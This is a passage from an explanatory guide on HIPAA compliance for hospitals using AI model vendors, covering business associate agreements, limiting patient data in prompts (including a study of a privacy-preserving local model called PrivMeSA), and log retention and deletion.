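The coverage is broader than in 2024, and zero retention is no longer a general condition for using the API. One of the four settings, "Eyes Off", lets OpenAI keep prompts and outputs in its abuse-monitoring logs but bars people from reviewing them unless the law requires it. Under another, OpenAI keeps content only when automated screening flags a possible violation. Unless the customer has signed separate terms, OpenAI may choose which setting applies. A hospital that has told its patients or its board that the vendor stores nothing should therefore find out which setting applies to it. In ChatGPT, OpenAI keeps conversations for the life of the services agreement unless users delete them or the customer sets a shorter period.

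The documents also conflict on Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The July guide forbids customers to process PHI in the cloud version of Codex, while the later web page lists that version as covered. The web page is probably more current, but the guide is part of the contract. A hospital analyst who wants to run Codex in the cloud on an extract of patient records should first get written confirmation from OpenAI.

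Such changes are frequent. OpenAI (2026) listed 21 eligible endpoints on January 8, and the web page listed 23 by late November. OpenAI published editions of the guide on March 27 and in July, less than four months apart, and reserved the right to revise it in both. The agreement does not cover new features until OpenAI lists them, so a hospital that reviewed the product when it signed needs to review it again when the vendor adds a feature.

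Taction Software's *BAAs With OpenAI, Anthropic, and AWS Bedrock*, a software vendor's guide, reports that Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer BAAs for enterprise model services, but warns that coverage varies by endpoint, feature, configuration and subcontractor. A hospital comparing these vendors can't infer their terms from OpenAI's, so it should ask each company for a dated document that specifies which services the BAA covers, which features it excludes, what data the vendor stores, and whether it trains on customer data.

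### From the hospital to the model maker

Many hospitals have no contract with the company that makes the model. In June 2026 Caspio (2026), which sells a platform for building business applications, announced a BAA with OpenAI. Health care customers on Caspio's HIPAA edition can now use its AI features on PHI, for instance to draft visit notes and discharge summaries. The hospital signs a BAA with Caspio, which has its own BAA with OpenAI.

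HHS extended the contract requirements down this chain in its 2013 rule. *Final HIPAA Omnibus Rule Brings Sweeping Changes to Health Care Privacy Law* (Hirsch and Deixler, 2013) described the expansion to business associates and their subcontractors as the rule's primary thrust. HHS estimated first-year compliance costs for the whole rule at $114 million to $225.4 million, including the cost of rewriting subcontracts (*Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules*, Federal Register, 2013).

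Each company can pass on only the permissions it has. If a hospital's business associate agreement forbids a startup to de-identify records, but the startup's contract with a model developer allows the developer to do so, that contract grants a permission the startup had no power to give.

A business associate agreement can also affect the vendor's customers. OpenAI's 2024 addendum calls a hospital that buys through an application vendor an "Upstream Customer". The vendor must get the hospital's written agreement to follow the law when using the service, tell the hospital about the output's limitations, and ensure that the hospital lets only qualified people use the output in care. A hospital may find these terms in its contract with the vendor without knowing that they came from OpenAI.

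The consequences of a missing BAA depend on which parties lack one. If the hospital has no BAA with the startup, the hospital's disclosure is impermissible from the first prompt, even if the startup has a flawless BAA with the developer. If both agreements are in place but the startup also sends every prompt to an error-tracking company without a BAA, the hospital's disclosure to the startup is still permitted, but the startup's disclosure to that company is not. The startup must report that disclosure to the hospital. If the hospital learns of a pattern of such violations, it must take reasonable steps to stop them and, if those fail, end the contract where feasible.

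Which agreement applies can also depend on the cloud host. Aptible, a company that sells hosting for health care software, explains that customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud are covered by their Microsoft BAA, not by one with OpenAI. A startup that has a BAA with OpenAI and moves its requests to Azure therefore needs a BAA with Microsoft before sending any patient charts.

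Morgan Lewis recommends confirming that BAAs explicitly permit access by every company in the AI operating environment, including subcontractors and hosts. This goes further than the regulation requires. In its 2024 BAA, OpenAI promises that subcontractors will accept the same restrictions but does not name any subcontractors. A hospital can ask the startup for a list of every company that receives prompts, outputs or logs, with the date of each company's BAA and the service it covers.

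### How coverage fails

Most failures leave a trace that a hospital can look for before anything leaks.

OpenAI does not offer a BAA for ChatGPT Business or the consumer plans Free, Plus and Pro, so a department that pays for a business plan can reasonably but wrongly assume that it is covered. The invoice shows which plan the department has. An API account does not come with a BAA either; OpenAI asks customers who need one to email a description of their company and use case. Verified individual clinicians can sign a BAA in the settings of ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to Aptible, which directs organizations with multiple users to ChatGPT for Healthcare.

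For API requests, the account console shows whether Modified Retention is active. The hospital or its vendor must check each organization identifier and each project, because activating the setting in one does not activate it in another.

A feature outside the agreement usually appears in the administrator's permission settings. OpenAI turns off uncovered features by default in its eligible workspaces, but an administrator can enable them for work that doesn't involve PHI. One such feature is "Improved memory", which draws on a user's past chats. Once it is on, the hospital depends on each clinician to remember not to use it with patient data, which seems a lot to expect of someone using the same window all day. It is safer to enable the feature only for staff who never handle PHI.

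PHI can also end up in the wrong part of a covered product. The July guide forbids it in support requests, user profiles and workspace names. The most likely accident is that a nurse reports a faulty summary by sending OpenAI a screenshot of it. The guide also bars hospitals from creating accounts for patients or their families on OpenAI's services, so adding a patient to a care team's workspace would break the terms even if every message were appropriate. The app may also store unfinished edits on a phone or laptop, where they are encrypted only if the customer encrypts the device.

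It is harder to notice when a BAA doesn't cover derived data, because there is no wrong setting to find. A model service produces summaries, usage statistics, search indexes and sometimes fine-tuned models from the PHI it receives. A search index may hold embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage so that software can find similar ones. If the BAA mentions only the records the hospital sent, the parties can later disagree about whether the vendor must delete everything it made from them. According to the July guide, OpenAI may keep one kind of derived data, the results of its automated safety screening, such as dates, counts and confidence scores, but these may not include customer content or summaries of it. A hospital can ask for equally specific terms on indexes, fine-tuned models and de-identified copies.

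### Existing agreements under the November 2026 rule

The amended Privacy Rule will require changes to some agreements already in force. The investment writer Gayed (2026), in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, gives the compliance date as July 19, 2027, but qualifying BAAs get extra time.

HHS did something similar in 2013. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reprints HHS's explanation that organizations could keep using an existing contract for up to a year past the compliance date if it had satisfied the earlier rules before HHS published the new ones, and if nobody renewed or modified it during a set period. A similar year would now run to July 2028, but the 2026 rule determines the actual length and conditions. If that rule also requires the contract to stay unchanged, an amendment that adds an AI feature could end the extra time. The 2013 provision did not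 cover vendors without a compliant agreement.

The new 15-day limit for patients' access requests gives hospitals a reason to revise some contracts early. A BAA that gives a vendor 20 days to hand over records worked under the old 30-day limit, but under the new one the hospital would miss its deadline unless it took an extension. This matters most in contracts with vendors that hold part of the medical record, such as a company that stores visit notes written by its model.

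Gayed reports that the rule removes telecommunications relay services, whose assistants connect deaf and hard-of-hearing callers, from the definition of a business associate. Business associate agreements with these services will become unnecessary, but a company that uses a model to transcribe clinic visits for the chart does different work and would still need one.

Hospitals may have to reopen their BAAs again soon afterwards. The proposed Security Rule would require revised agreements and written verification, at least every 12 months, that business associates have certain safeguards in place. HHS now projects final action in July 2027, the same month as the Privacy Rule's compliance date, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*. That projection has already slipped from May 2026, so hospitals have little reason to delay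 a needed amendment to combine it with the Security Rule changes.

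## Limiting what goes into the prompt

A hospital with a signed BAA and a covered product may send PHI to a model vendor, but it still has to decide how much of the chart to send. When covered entities and business associates use PHI, disclose it, or request it from another covered entity or business associate, HIPAA's minimum necessary standard (45 CFR 164.502(b)) requires them to make reasonable efforts to limit it to the minimum needed for the purpose. A single prompt can now hold years of notes, so technical limits no longer force a hospital to be selective.

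### The standard and its exceptions

A companion provision, 45 CFR 164.514(d), sets out what a covered entity must do. For internal uses, it must identify which staff need PHI for their work and which categories they need, and limit their access accordingly. For routine disclosures, it needs policies or standard protocols that limit the PHI to what is reasonably necessary. It must review other disclosures individually. It may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify why the purpose requires the whole record.

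The hypothetical hospital's 2,000 chart summaries a day are routine, so the hospital has to write a protocol for the prompts but doesn't have to review each one. The protocol might limit the prompt for a discharge summary to notes from the current admission, the medication list and known allergies. It might allow the whole chart for a transfer summary, because the receiving team has never met the patient.

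The standard has six exceptions:

- disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, or requests by one
- uses or disclosures made to the patient
- uses or disclosures the patient has authorized in writing
- disclosures to HHS for enforcement
- uses or disclosures required by law
- uses or disclosures required to comply with HIPAA's own rules, such as its standard billing transactions

The treatment exception covers disclosures and requests but not internal uses, so a hospital that runs a model on its own servers still has to follow the minimum necessary standard. This is seldom a heavy burden, because HHS guidance lets a hospital give doctors and nurses access to the entire record as needed for treatment if its policies say so and give a reason. A self-hosted summarizer can therefore read the full chart when the clinician using it is entitled to do so. A billing tool on the same server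 needs narrower access because it has a different purpose.

### Is a treatment prompt exempt?

Suppose a physician asks a vendor's model whether Mrs. Alvarez's warfarin dose is right, and the software attaches her chart. The purpose is treatment, but the vendor receiving the chart is not treating her. Whether the minimum necessary standard applies depends on whether the purpose of the disclosure matters more than the recipient's role.

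If the exception depends on who receives the information, the standard applies to disclosures to a model vendor, because the exception covers disclosures "to" a health care provider and the vendor is a business associate. The rest of the rule supports this reading. When HHS wanted to exempt everything done for a given reason, as with uses and disclosures required by law, it did not specify a recipient, but it did specify one in the exception for treatment.

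A purpose-based reading would exempt the prompt because the vendor only helps a provider deliver treatment. The physician requested the information and receives the answer, and a business associate generally acts under the hospital's permissions. A health information exchange, a network that carries records between providers, is a reasonable analogy. The company running the exchange may be a business associate, but the sending hospital does not have to trim a chart that another clinician needs for treatment.

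The analogy fails because an exchange delivers the chart to a second provider, while a model vendor receives the chart and delivers something else. The physician's request adds little support either. The standard regulates requests made to another covered entity or business associate, so when a physician opens a chart in the hospital's own system, the hospital is using PHI rather than requesting it. Sending that chart to the vendor is a separate disclosure.

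A vendor could also try to qualify as a health care provider, but that would be awkward for a company that has signed a business associate agreement.

The regulation's text supports the recipient-based reading, whereas the purpose-based reading rests on analogy, so a hospital should assume that the standard applies to treatment prompts sent to vendors. Clinicians can still ask for what they need. Treatment is a broad purpose, so a difficult diagnosis may justify sending a great deal. But the hospital needs a better reason for the amount it sends than that the software attaches everything.

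The vendor is unlikely to supply that reason. The minimum necessary clause in OpenAI's 2024 agreement protects OpenAI if a hospital sends too much patient information, but it does not make the disclosure lawful.

### The exception for care coordination

In January 2021 HHS proposed a further exception to the standard. According to NCVHS (2026), the committee that advises HHS on health data, the exception would have applied when a health plan received PHI to coordinate one person's care or manage that person's case, but not for work on whole populations. For example, a hospital could have sent a patient's full chart to an insurer's nurse who was arranging the patient's home care. It would still have had to limit the data it sent for a project to find every member with poorly controlled diabetes.

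In July 2026 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine listed this exception among the changes the final rule might include. The firm also wrongly inferred that HHS would leave the deadline for patients' access requests to a separate rulemaking, so its forecast is weak evidence that HHS adopted the exception. Before relying on the exception, a hospital should look for it in the amended text of 45 CFR 164.502(b)(2) and, if it is not there, work from the six exceptions above.

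Gayed reports that the final rule did add a related permission, 45 CFR 164.506(c)(6), which lets covered entities disclose PHI without authorization to social services agencies, community organizations and similar third parties for an individual's care coordination. His example is a diabetic patient who keeps missing appointments because of a housing problem. The permission lets the insurer's care manager talk to the housing agency. It does not by itself let the manager send the agency the patient's whole chart, because a separate requirement limits how much PHI can be disclosed.

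Neither change would exempt a model prompt. The proposed exception depended on a health plan receiving the PHI, and the new permission depends on an organization that provides social or community services, but a model vendor is neither of these. If the care manager uses a vendor's model to draft a letter to the housing agency, the insurer makes two disclosures and has to limit both. The prompt might need to include the dates of the missed appointments and the reason for them, while the agency may need to know only that unstable housing is interfering with the patient's care.

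### Four ways to build the prompt

Suppose Mrs. Alvarez's chart contains 300 notes averaging 1,000 tokens, and 12 of them mention bleeding or earlier changes to her warfarin dose. The hospital has four main options.

If the hospital sends the whole chart, the vendor receives all 300 notes, or about 300,000 tokens, including 288 notes that are irrelevant to the question. If all 2,000 daily requests involved charts like this one, the hospital would send 600,000 notes a day, of which only 24,000 would be relevant. Sending everything avoids the risk that a search step will miss an important note, but the model may still overlook that note or rely on an old medication list that somebody copied forward for years. Whole-chart prompts are easiest to justify for tasks that cover the whole chart, such as writing a summary for a new primary care physician.

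**Retrieving selected notes.** The software searches the chart and sends only what it finds. With a perfect search, the vendor would receive 12 notes, or 4% of the chart. A realistic search might return 20 notes, of which 11 are relevant, and miss the one that records a stomach bleed in 2019. Widening the search to 40 notes might catch all 12, along with 28 irrelevant ones. That would probably be worthwhile, because 260 notes would still stay in the hospital and the standard requires reasonable efforts, not a perfect selection.

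Simple filters by date, department or note type can do much to limit what goes into the prompt, and an auditor can check them more easily than a search by meaning. However, a system that uses retrieval can still send a lot of text to the model, as the large token totals for Duke's Scout show.

Building the search index can also disclose notes that the prompt leaves out. Many systems find relevant notes by first converting every note into an embedding. If an outside company computes the embeddings, the hospital has disclosed all 300 notes to that company before the physician asks anything, even if the model vendor later receives only 12.

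Before sending the 12 notes, the software masks names, addresses and record numbers with placeholders, then restores them in the answer. To judge Mrs. Alvarez's warfarin dose, the model needs her age, her other medicines and the order of events, but not her surname. The software should therefore preserve the intervals between dates even if it changes the dates themselves. Masking can cause errors, for example if the software gives a patient and her daughter the same placeholder.

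The HITECH Act gives hospitals a reason to mask notes where possible. It made a limited data set the default for meeting HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, where practicable, until HHS issued guidance on that standard. A limited data set omits names and other direct identifiers but can keep dates and towns. The act gave HHS 18 months to issue the guidance, but HHS was still planning it in 2013. Masked notes generally remain PHI unless they also pass one of HIPAA's formal de-identification tests, so the hospital still needs a BAA with the vendor.

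**Filtering through a local model.** A smaller model on the hospital's servers processes the chart and sends only the necessary questions to a stronger remote model. It might send a question about how a particular antibiotic affects warfarin in an older adult with reduced kidney function, without sending any of the 300 notes. This can reduce disclosure the most, but it depends on how well the local model selects what to reveal. The remote model may also request more details, and each answer adds to what the vendor knows.

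### PrivMeSA

*PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this fourth approach on records of real emergency department visits. In its system, a local model controls the case. It can read vital signs, medications and summaries of earlier visits, order tests, and wait for results. It then predicts the main diagnosis, whether the patient went home, and, for admitted patients, whether the hospital would record any procedure during the stay.

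The local model can query three remote specialists, one for test results, one for diagnosis and one for the decision to admit or discharge. All three are copies of GPT-5.6-Luna with different instructions, and none has access to the record. A specialist may request one more fact before answering, which the local model can refuse to provide. For instance, the diagnosis specialist requests facts about work and exposures, while the admission specialist requests facts about home and household.

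Before a question leaves the hospital, the system searches a local store of lessons from earlier consultations for an answer. The local model can use a stored lesson, continue without help, or revise the question and send it. After each case, another local model rewrites the specialists' answers as general lessons for use with later patients. The rewriting could leave patient details in the lessons, so a hospital should protect the store like its other PHI.

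The researchers trained the local model by reinforcement learning, which rewards behavior that scores well. The main parts of the score were:

reward = accuracy + 0.5 × discretion + 0.4 × anonymity

Discretion is the share of planted personal details that the model withheld. The records were already de-identified, so the researchers added invented names, employers, home addresses and next of kin. Anonymity depends on how many patients fit the clinical facts in the outgoing messages. Its scale is logarithmic, so going from 10 matching patients to 100 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The researchers scored all the messages in a visit together, because facts that identify nobody on their own can identify a patient when combined.

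The researchers measured re-identification by using a separate model as an attacker. It extracted facts such as age, sex, vital signs and the patient's complaint from the messages, and software then counted the matching patients in a registry of 205,504 people. The researchers called this count *k* and reported how often it was ten or lower. They also linked visits by keeping only the patients who matched the messages from every visit. If one visit matches 4,000 patients and another matches 3,000, perhaps only eight patients match both.

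The main test compared PrivMeSA with two untrained systems on 100 patients with three to ten visits each. In the first, delegation, a local model consulted the same specialists under written instructions to protect privacy. The second, PAPILLON, rewrote each outgoing message before sending it to a single remote model.

| Local model | System | Mean accuracy | Visits that revealed a personal detail | Visits with *k* ≤ 10 | Patients with *k* ≤ 10 after linking |
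|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Delegation | 56.4% | 94.3% | 48% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 12B | PAPILLON | 52.6% | 21.2% | 1% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | PrivMeSA | 59.2% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | Delegation | 42.5% | 98.0% | 74% | 99% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | PAPILLON | 42.0% | 79.9% | 42% | 91% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | PrivMeSA | 58.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

The delegation results suggest that hospitals cannot rely on the system's instructions alone to protect patients' personal details. The instructions told the local model not to reveal registration details and to use age ranges, but it still gave out personal details when the specialists asked for them. The messages from a patient's linked visits typically matched only one person in the registry with Gemma, compared with 3,588 with PrivMeSA.

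In one case, an 81-year-old woman arrived short of breath. Delegation described her so precisely that only two registry patients matched. PrivMeSA described her as an older adult and withheld her occupation, which left 22,799 possible matches, and it answered both the diagnosis and procedure questions correctly. PAPILLON hid her exact age, but its local model's prompt stated that she had not had an invasive procedure, although the local model had been unable to confirm this. The remote model then relied on that statement.

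The Gemma version was also run through 897 visits, starting with an empty lesson store. As the store grew, the system sent 15% fewer messages than an identical system without stored lessons, and its accuracy was equal or slightly better throughout. Sending fewer messages is the simplest form of minimization for a hospital, since a question that stays inside the hospital creates no new disclosure.

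### How far to trust the privacy results

The attacker in this test could compare messages with a registry of the whole patient population. A model vendor would not normally have such a registry, so the counts may overstate the risk from the vendor. The counts are more realistic for someone who obtains both the vendor's logs and another set of hospital records. They may also be too low, because the attacker model may have missed clues that a person would notice.

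The threshold of ten also has no legal force. A message doesn't stop being PHI under HIPAA just because 11 people match it. A hospital could use *k* as one measure of whether its efforts to limit what goes into prompts are working, but it would still have to decide whether each kind of message needs the facts it contains.

A more serious weakness is that the low leak rate depends on training against the kinds of questions the system will face. Wang and colleagues trained a version of PrivMeSA with specialists that never requested personal information, then tested it with specialists that did. This version was almost as accurate as the full system, but it revealed a personal detail in 80.8% of cases. If a vendor changed its model so that it asked about travel or family history in a new way, the local model might answer. A hospital using this design should repeat the privacy test whenever either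 model changes, and should also block known identifiers with ordinary software.

The hospital also should not treat a remote model's request as proof that the information is necessary. HIPAA sometimes lets a covered entity rely on a request as the minimum necessary, for example when the request comes from another covered entity, or when a professional working as the entity's business associate states that the information is the minimum necessary. A model instructed to request a patient's employer is neither a covered entity nor such a professional.

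### What less context costs

GPT-5.6-Luna had an accuracy of 62.3% when working directly with the full record, and PrivMeSA scored 3.1 percentage points lower. The gap was larger for diagnosis, where PrivMeSA scored 38% and GPT-5.6-Luna 43%. These tasks are hard because the test set has 94 diagnosis categories, but a five-point loss could matter to patients. A hospital could reasonably cite that loss to justify sending more information for difficult diagnoses than for routine summaries.

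The table does not show that withholding information improves answers, because PrivMeSA had trained on the three tasks, while delegation and PAPILLON had not. A Gemma model trained to work without remote advice reached 56.2%, practically the same as untrained delegation, and sent nothing to a vendor. Remote advice raised the trained model's accuracy by another three points, with most of the benefit in diagnosis. On admission decisions, the trained local model did slightly better alone (71.3%) than with remote advice (69.2%). A hospital with the skills to train a local model might reasonably use it alone for admission decisions and consult a remote model only for diagnoses.

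The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary retrieval. Its comparisons change the model, the training and the available information together, so they cannot show how much worse an answer becomes when a search returns 20 notes instead of 300. Predicting an admission is also different from writing a summary, where leaving out one allergy can make an otherwise accurate text dangerous.

A hospital can use its own requests to test whether retrieved notes are enough. It could take 200 recent questions, answer each one from the whole chart and again from the retrieved notes, and ask clinicians to compare the answers without knowing which is which. Using a model on its own servers would avoid sending extra PHI to a vendor. If clinicians find the answers equally good, the hospital will struggle to justify sending whole charts for that task. If the answers from retrieved notes repeatedly miss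 old bleeds or drug reactions, the hospital should widen the search, and it will have evidence for the specific justification HIPAA requires for sending an entire record.

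## Keeping, securing and deleting logs

A hospital that sends a vendor 12 notes instead of 300 still has to know what happens to those 12 after the model answers, because software often stores prompts and outputs by default. HIPAA requires hospitals to record activity in their systems, but mostly lets them decide whether and how long to keep the text itself.

### Copies left by one request

When a physician asks about Mrs. Alvarez's warfarin dose, the request can leave six kinds of copy.

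| Copy | What it holds | Who controls it | Which rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application log | Prompt, output, user, patient and time | Hospital, or the company that supplies the application | Security Rule; Privacy Rule for any reuse; BAA if a company holds it |
| Abuse-monitoring store | Prompts and outputs that the vendor keeps to detect misuse | Model vendor | Security Rule, which binds the vendor directly; BAA |
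| Cache | Recently fetched records, or a partly processed prompt | Whoever runs the server | Security Rule, however short the storage |
| Search index | Embeddings, usually beside the passages they represent | Hospital or an index host | Security Rule; BAA with any host |
| Debugging and evaluation tools | Failed requests, and real cases saved as tests | Software team or an outside tool company | Security Rule; BAA with the tool company; Privacy Rule for the new purpose |
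| Audio recording | The conversation during the visit | Hospital or the company that supplies the transcription tool | Security and Privacy Rules; BAA; state recording and notice laws |

Debugging tools are easy to overlook because developers often add them after the contract review. A developer who saves Mrs. Alvarez's case as a permanent test removes it from the normal deletion schedule. Similarly, deleting a prompt from the application log does not delete the same passage from a search index.

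Audio can reveal more than the note made from it, including a relative's remarks or something the patient said that the physician chose to leave out. Physicians Practice's *HHS OCR's continued enforcement under its Risk Analysis Initiative* (2026) warns that recordings add privacy risks and that transcription can introduce errors. Once the clinician has checked and signed the note, the hospital may have little reason to keep the recording, but that recording may be the only way to settle a later dispute about what the patient said. The hospital should decide in advance whether to keep recordings and not leave the decision to the vendor's default.

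### Access records and prompt text

The Security Rule requires audit controls, which are hardware, software or procedures that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic PHI (45 CFR 164.312(b)). A separate provision requires regular reviews of records such as audit logs and access reports. Neither provision requires a hospital to store the full text of prompts and outputs.

A useful access record for the warfarin question might show that Dr. Lin opened the summarizer for patient 88012 at 9:14 a.m., that the software fetched 12 notes, listed by identifier, and that it sent them to a specific version of a vendor's model. The record takes a few lines, while the prompt contains about 12,000 tokens of clinical text. The record is normally PHI too, because it links a patient to a hospital and perhaps to a clinic, but a thief would learn much less from it than from the prompt.

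The AI vendor Cognetryx claims in its marketing that audit logs must include the prompt, the records the model read, the answer, and enough context to reproduce the exchange. The Security Rule contains no such list, though logging all of this may be a sensible design for some tools.

A record that someone "used the assistant" would still contain too little detail. If an employee asks a tool to find every patient with HIV, an investigator needs to know which charts it searched and what it returned. Logging the identifiers of the notes usually provides this without storing a second copy of them. The identifiers are not always enough to reproduce the answer, because a clinician may later amend a note and a model can answer the same prompt differently.

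HHS describes two investigations that show why organizations need to keep access records for a long time. In one, a medical center employee improperly opened the records of more than 12,000 patients over seven months and sold some of the information to an identity theft ring. In the other, an intruder was inside a business associate's network for more than 18 months before the company noticed, and the attack affected over 200,000 people. Deleting access records after 30 days would have destroyed most of the evidence in either case.

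### The six-year rule

HIPAA's six-year retention period, in 45 CFR 164.316(b), applies to written security policies and procedures, and to written records of any action, activity or assessment that the Security Rule requires an organization to document. It doesn't cover all logs, though vendors and consultants often claim it does. The period runs from the date the organization created the document or the date it was last in effect, whichever is later.

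A hospital's log retention policy and risk analysis therefore fall under the six-year rule. Raw prompts do not, because the Security Rule does not require the hospital to create them. It is less clear whether the rule covers raw access records. The audit controls provision requires systems to record activity but sets no retention period, and some lawyers treat those records as documentation to be safe. A hospital should at least keep a written record of its log reviews, including what it looked for and found.

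Some of the confusion comes from a second six-year period in 45 CFR 164.528, which lets patients ask for a list of certain disclosures made in the previous six years. The list excludes disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations, so most prompts don't appear on it. A disclosure to an outside researcher without the patient's authorization generally has to appear, but the hospital can meet this duty by recording the date, recipient, purpose and a brief description of the information disclosed.

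Other laws can require longer storage. State law sets retention periods for medical records, and a summary that a physician files in the chart has to stay there as long as the rest of the chart.

### What 30 days of prompts adds up to

If the hypothetical hospital keeps every prompt and output from its 2,000 daily requests for 30 days, its log will always hold 60,000 requests after the first month. If each patient has four requests in the log, it covers 15,000 people. A vendor that also stores the requests for 30 days has a second copy of all 60,000, so the hospital has to protect its own log and rely on the vendor to protect the copy.

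Backups can extend the retention period. If the hospital's backup system keeps deleted files for another 35 days, each request remains stored for 65 days, and an intruder who reaches the backups could find 130,000 requests. If the hospital mistakenly applied a six-year retention rule, it would accumulate about 4.4 million.

A seven-day log would hold only 14,000 requests, but that may be too short a period to investigate mistakes, since a pharmacist might discover on day 20 that a summary omitted a penicillin allergy. The hospital could keep all prompts for 30 days, keep reported errors until it has finished investigating them, and set aside a random 1% for quality checks. That sample would add 20 requests a day, or 7,300 in total if the hospital kept each one for a year.

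The hospital should also test whether deletion works. It could invent a patient with an unusual name, run a few requests about that patient, and search every store for the name after the deletion date. If the name turns up in an error-tracking tool, for example, the retention policy missed a copy.

Hospitals also need a way to pause scheduled deletion. Physicians Practice discusses whether deleting ChatGPT histories could violate HIPAA or destroy evidence, after a federal judge in New York found that a defendant's exchanges with a public AI platform were not privileged. HIPAA does not generally require hospitals to keep chats, but a hospital that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, even if it would normally delete that evidence the same night. Routine deletion before that point is much easier to defend, especially if the hospital followed a written schedule.

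### Whether patients can demand stored prompts

Patients have a right to see and copy their PHI in the designated record set. Under 45 CFR 164.501, this set includes medical and billing records and any other records the hospital uses, even in part, to make decisions about individuals. A log used this way is part of the set wherever it is stored, even if the hospital calls it technical data.

A summary filed in the chart is clearly part of the designated record set. An output that a physician read, relied on and closed without filing is harder to classify. If the hospital stores that output where clinicians can use it for later decisions, the patient has a good claim to access it. The claim is weaker if only engineers can open the log and they use it to measure error rates, because HHS guidance excludes quality records that are not used to make decisions about individuals.

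Most of a typical prompt is copied from the chart. HIPAA requires a hospital to provide the same information only once, even if it holds several copies, so a patient who receives the 12 notes need not receive them again in a prompt. But the physician's typed question may exist nowhere else. A question such as "could this be early dementia?" might matter a great deal to the patient, and if the physician acted on the answer, it is hard to argue that the question played no part in a decision.

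HHS has not settled how these tests apply to prompts. The law firm Baker Donelson's *New and Updated HIPAA Privacy Rule FAQs* advises providers to check that data warehouses and other repositories can support complete responses to access requests. That check should include any store of AI outputs that clinicians use.

The November 2026 Privacy Rule amendments could strengthen patients' claims to electronic copies. Pennic reports that the new definition of an electronic health record covers records that clinicians and staff create, gather, manage and consult. A chat history that physicians reopen during treatment fits that definition better than an engineer's error log.

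A 30-day deletion schedule could also destroy an output after the patient asks for it but before the hospital responds. Even under the new 15-day deadline, a hospital that takes the one 30-day extension will have 45 days to answer. The hospital should therefore suspend deletion of the relevant records as soon as a request arrives.

### Zero data retention

HIPAA does not require zero data retention, the setting under which a vendor stores neither the prompt nor the output. A vendor that is a business associate may store PHI if the BAA permits it and the vendor protects the data. Zero data retention still means that a breach exposes less, because an intruder who gets into the vendor's log store will not find earlier prompts there.

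The setting has several common exceptions. Features such as uploaded files, saved conversations and long-running jobs need storage to work. Some vendors keep a partly processed form of a prompt for minutes or hours to answer follow-up requests faster. Vendors may also keep content that their automated screening flags, screening results that contain no patient text, or content they must retain by law. A hospital should ask about each exception separately, since two vendors can use the same name for different settings.

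The model vendor's zero-retention setting also doesn't affect the hospital's own copies. If the application logs every prompt and an error-tracking company receives a report of every failure, thousands of prompts can still be stored outside the vendor's systems.

Vendors lose some ability to detect misuse when they delete the text of every request. Screening requests as they arrive can catch obviously dangerous ones, but some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For example, someone who steals a hospital's access key might send 5,000 requests that each look harmless. The vendor could still notice the unusual volume from its usage counts, but it could not read what the thief had asked.

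Zero retention also makes medical errors harder for the vendor to investigate. If a model update makes summaries drop allergies, the vendor cannot search old outputs for other examples and must rely on the hospital to find and report them. A hospital that chooses zero retention at the vendor should therefore usually keep its own well-protected log for a short time. The 60,000 requests are then stored in one place under the hospital's control, and the hospital can send the vendor a few masked examples when something goes wrong.

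### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court order can also override a vendor's promise to delete data. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but on May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other newspapers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they argued that deleted chats might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles.

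The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero retention agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API requests under zero retention. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October, Judge Wang approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve new logs as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts the newspapers had identified.

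If a resident had pasted a discharge note into a personal ChatGPT account in June 2025 and deleted the chat that evening, OpenAI would have been legally required to keep the note. Even if HIPAA had applied to OpenAI, it would have done little to help the patient, because the Privacy Rule permits disclosures that a court order expressly authorizes.

The order did not affect hospitals that followed OpenAI's 2024 healthcare terms, because those terms covered only ChatGPT Enterprise and the zero retention API. A similar order today could reach more hospital data, because OpenAI's newer terms also allow settings under which it stores some prompts and outputs. Zero retention protects against such orders better than a promise to delete after 30 days, because a court cannot order a vendor to preserve text it never stored. However, a court could try to make the vendor start storing text.

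### Risk analysis

The current Security Rule requires covered entities and business associates to accurately and thoroughly assess the risks to all the electronic PHI they hold, and then reduce them to a reasonable and appropriate level. Under HHS guidance, an organization assesses risk by finding where PHI enters, moves and is stored, identifying threats and weaknesses, estimating how likely each threat is to succeed and how much harm it would do, and then assigning and documenting a level of risk.

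One threat to the hospital's 30-day log is an intruder who steals an administrator's password. The matching weakness is a log store that requires only a password, and the theft could expose 60,000 requests. The hospital could add a second login step, let fewer people open the log, mask names before storage or shorten the retention period. It should also consider integrity and availability, since someone can hide the theft by altering the access log, and the hospital may be unable to trace an error if the log store fails.

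The current rule calls encryption an "addressable" safeguard, which many organizations misread as optional. The hospital must use encryption if it is reasonable and appropriate. Otherwise, the hospital must document why it is not and adopt an equivalent measure if one is reasonable. HHS considers encryption reasonable in most circumstances because most software now includes it.

HHS expects organizations to include AI tools in this analysis under the existing rule. An organization must consider the type and amount of PHI the tool accesses, who receives the data, and who receives the output. It must also repeat the analysis when its systems change. For example, a hospital that reviewed its summarizer in January should review it again if the vendor adds a memory feature in June.

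When HHS audited 166 covered entities and 41 business associates in 2016 and 2017, only 14% of the covered entities and 17% of the business associates were substantially meeting their risk analysis duties. Providers often submitted a security vendor's paperwork without an analysis, or assumed that a product they had bought satisfied the whole Security Rule. A hospital could easily make the same mistake with a model vendor's security certificate, which doesn't cover the hospital's own logs. OCR has made missing risk analyses an enforcement priority, and by March 2026 it had reached 12 settlements under that initiative.

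### The January 2025 proposal

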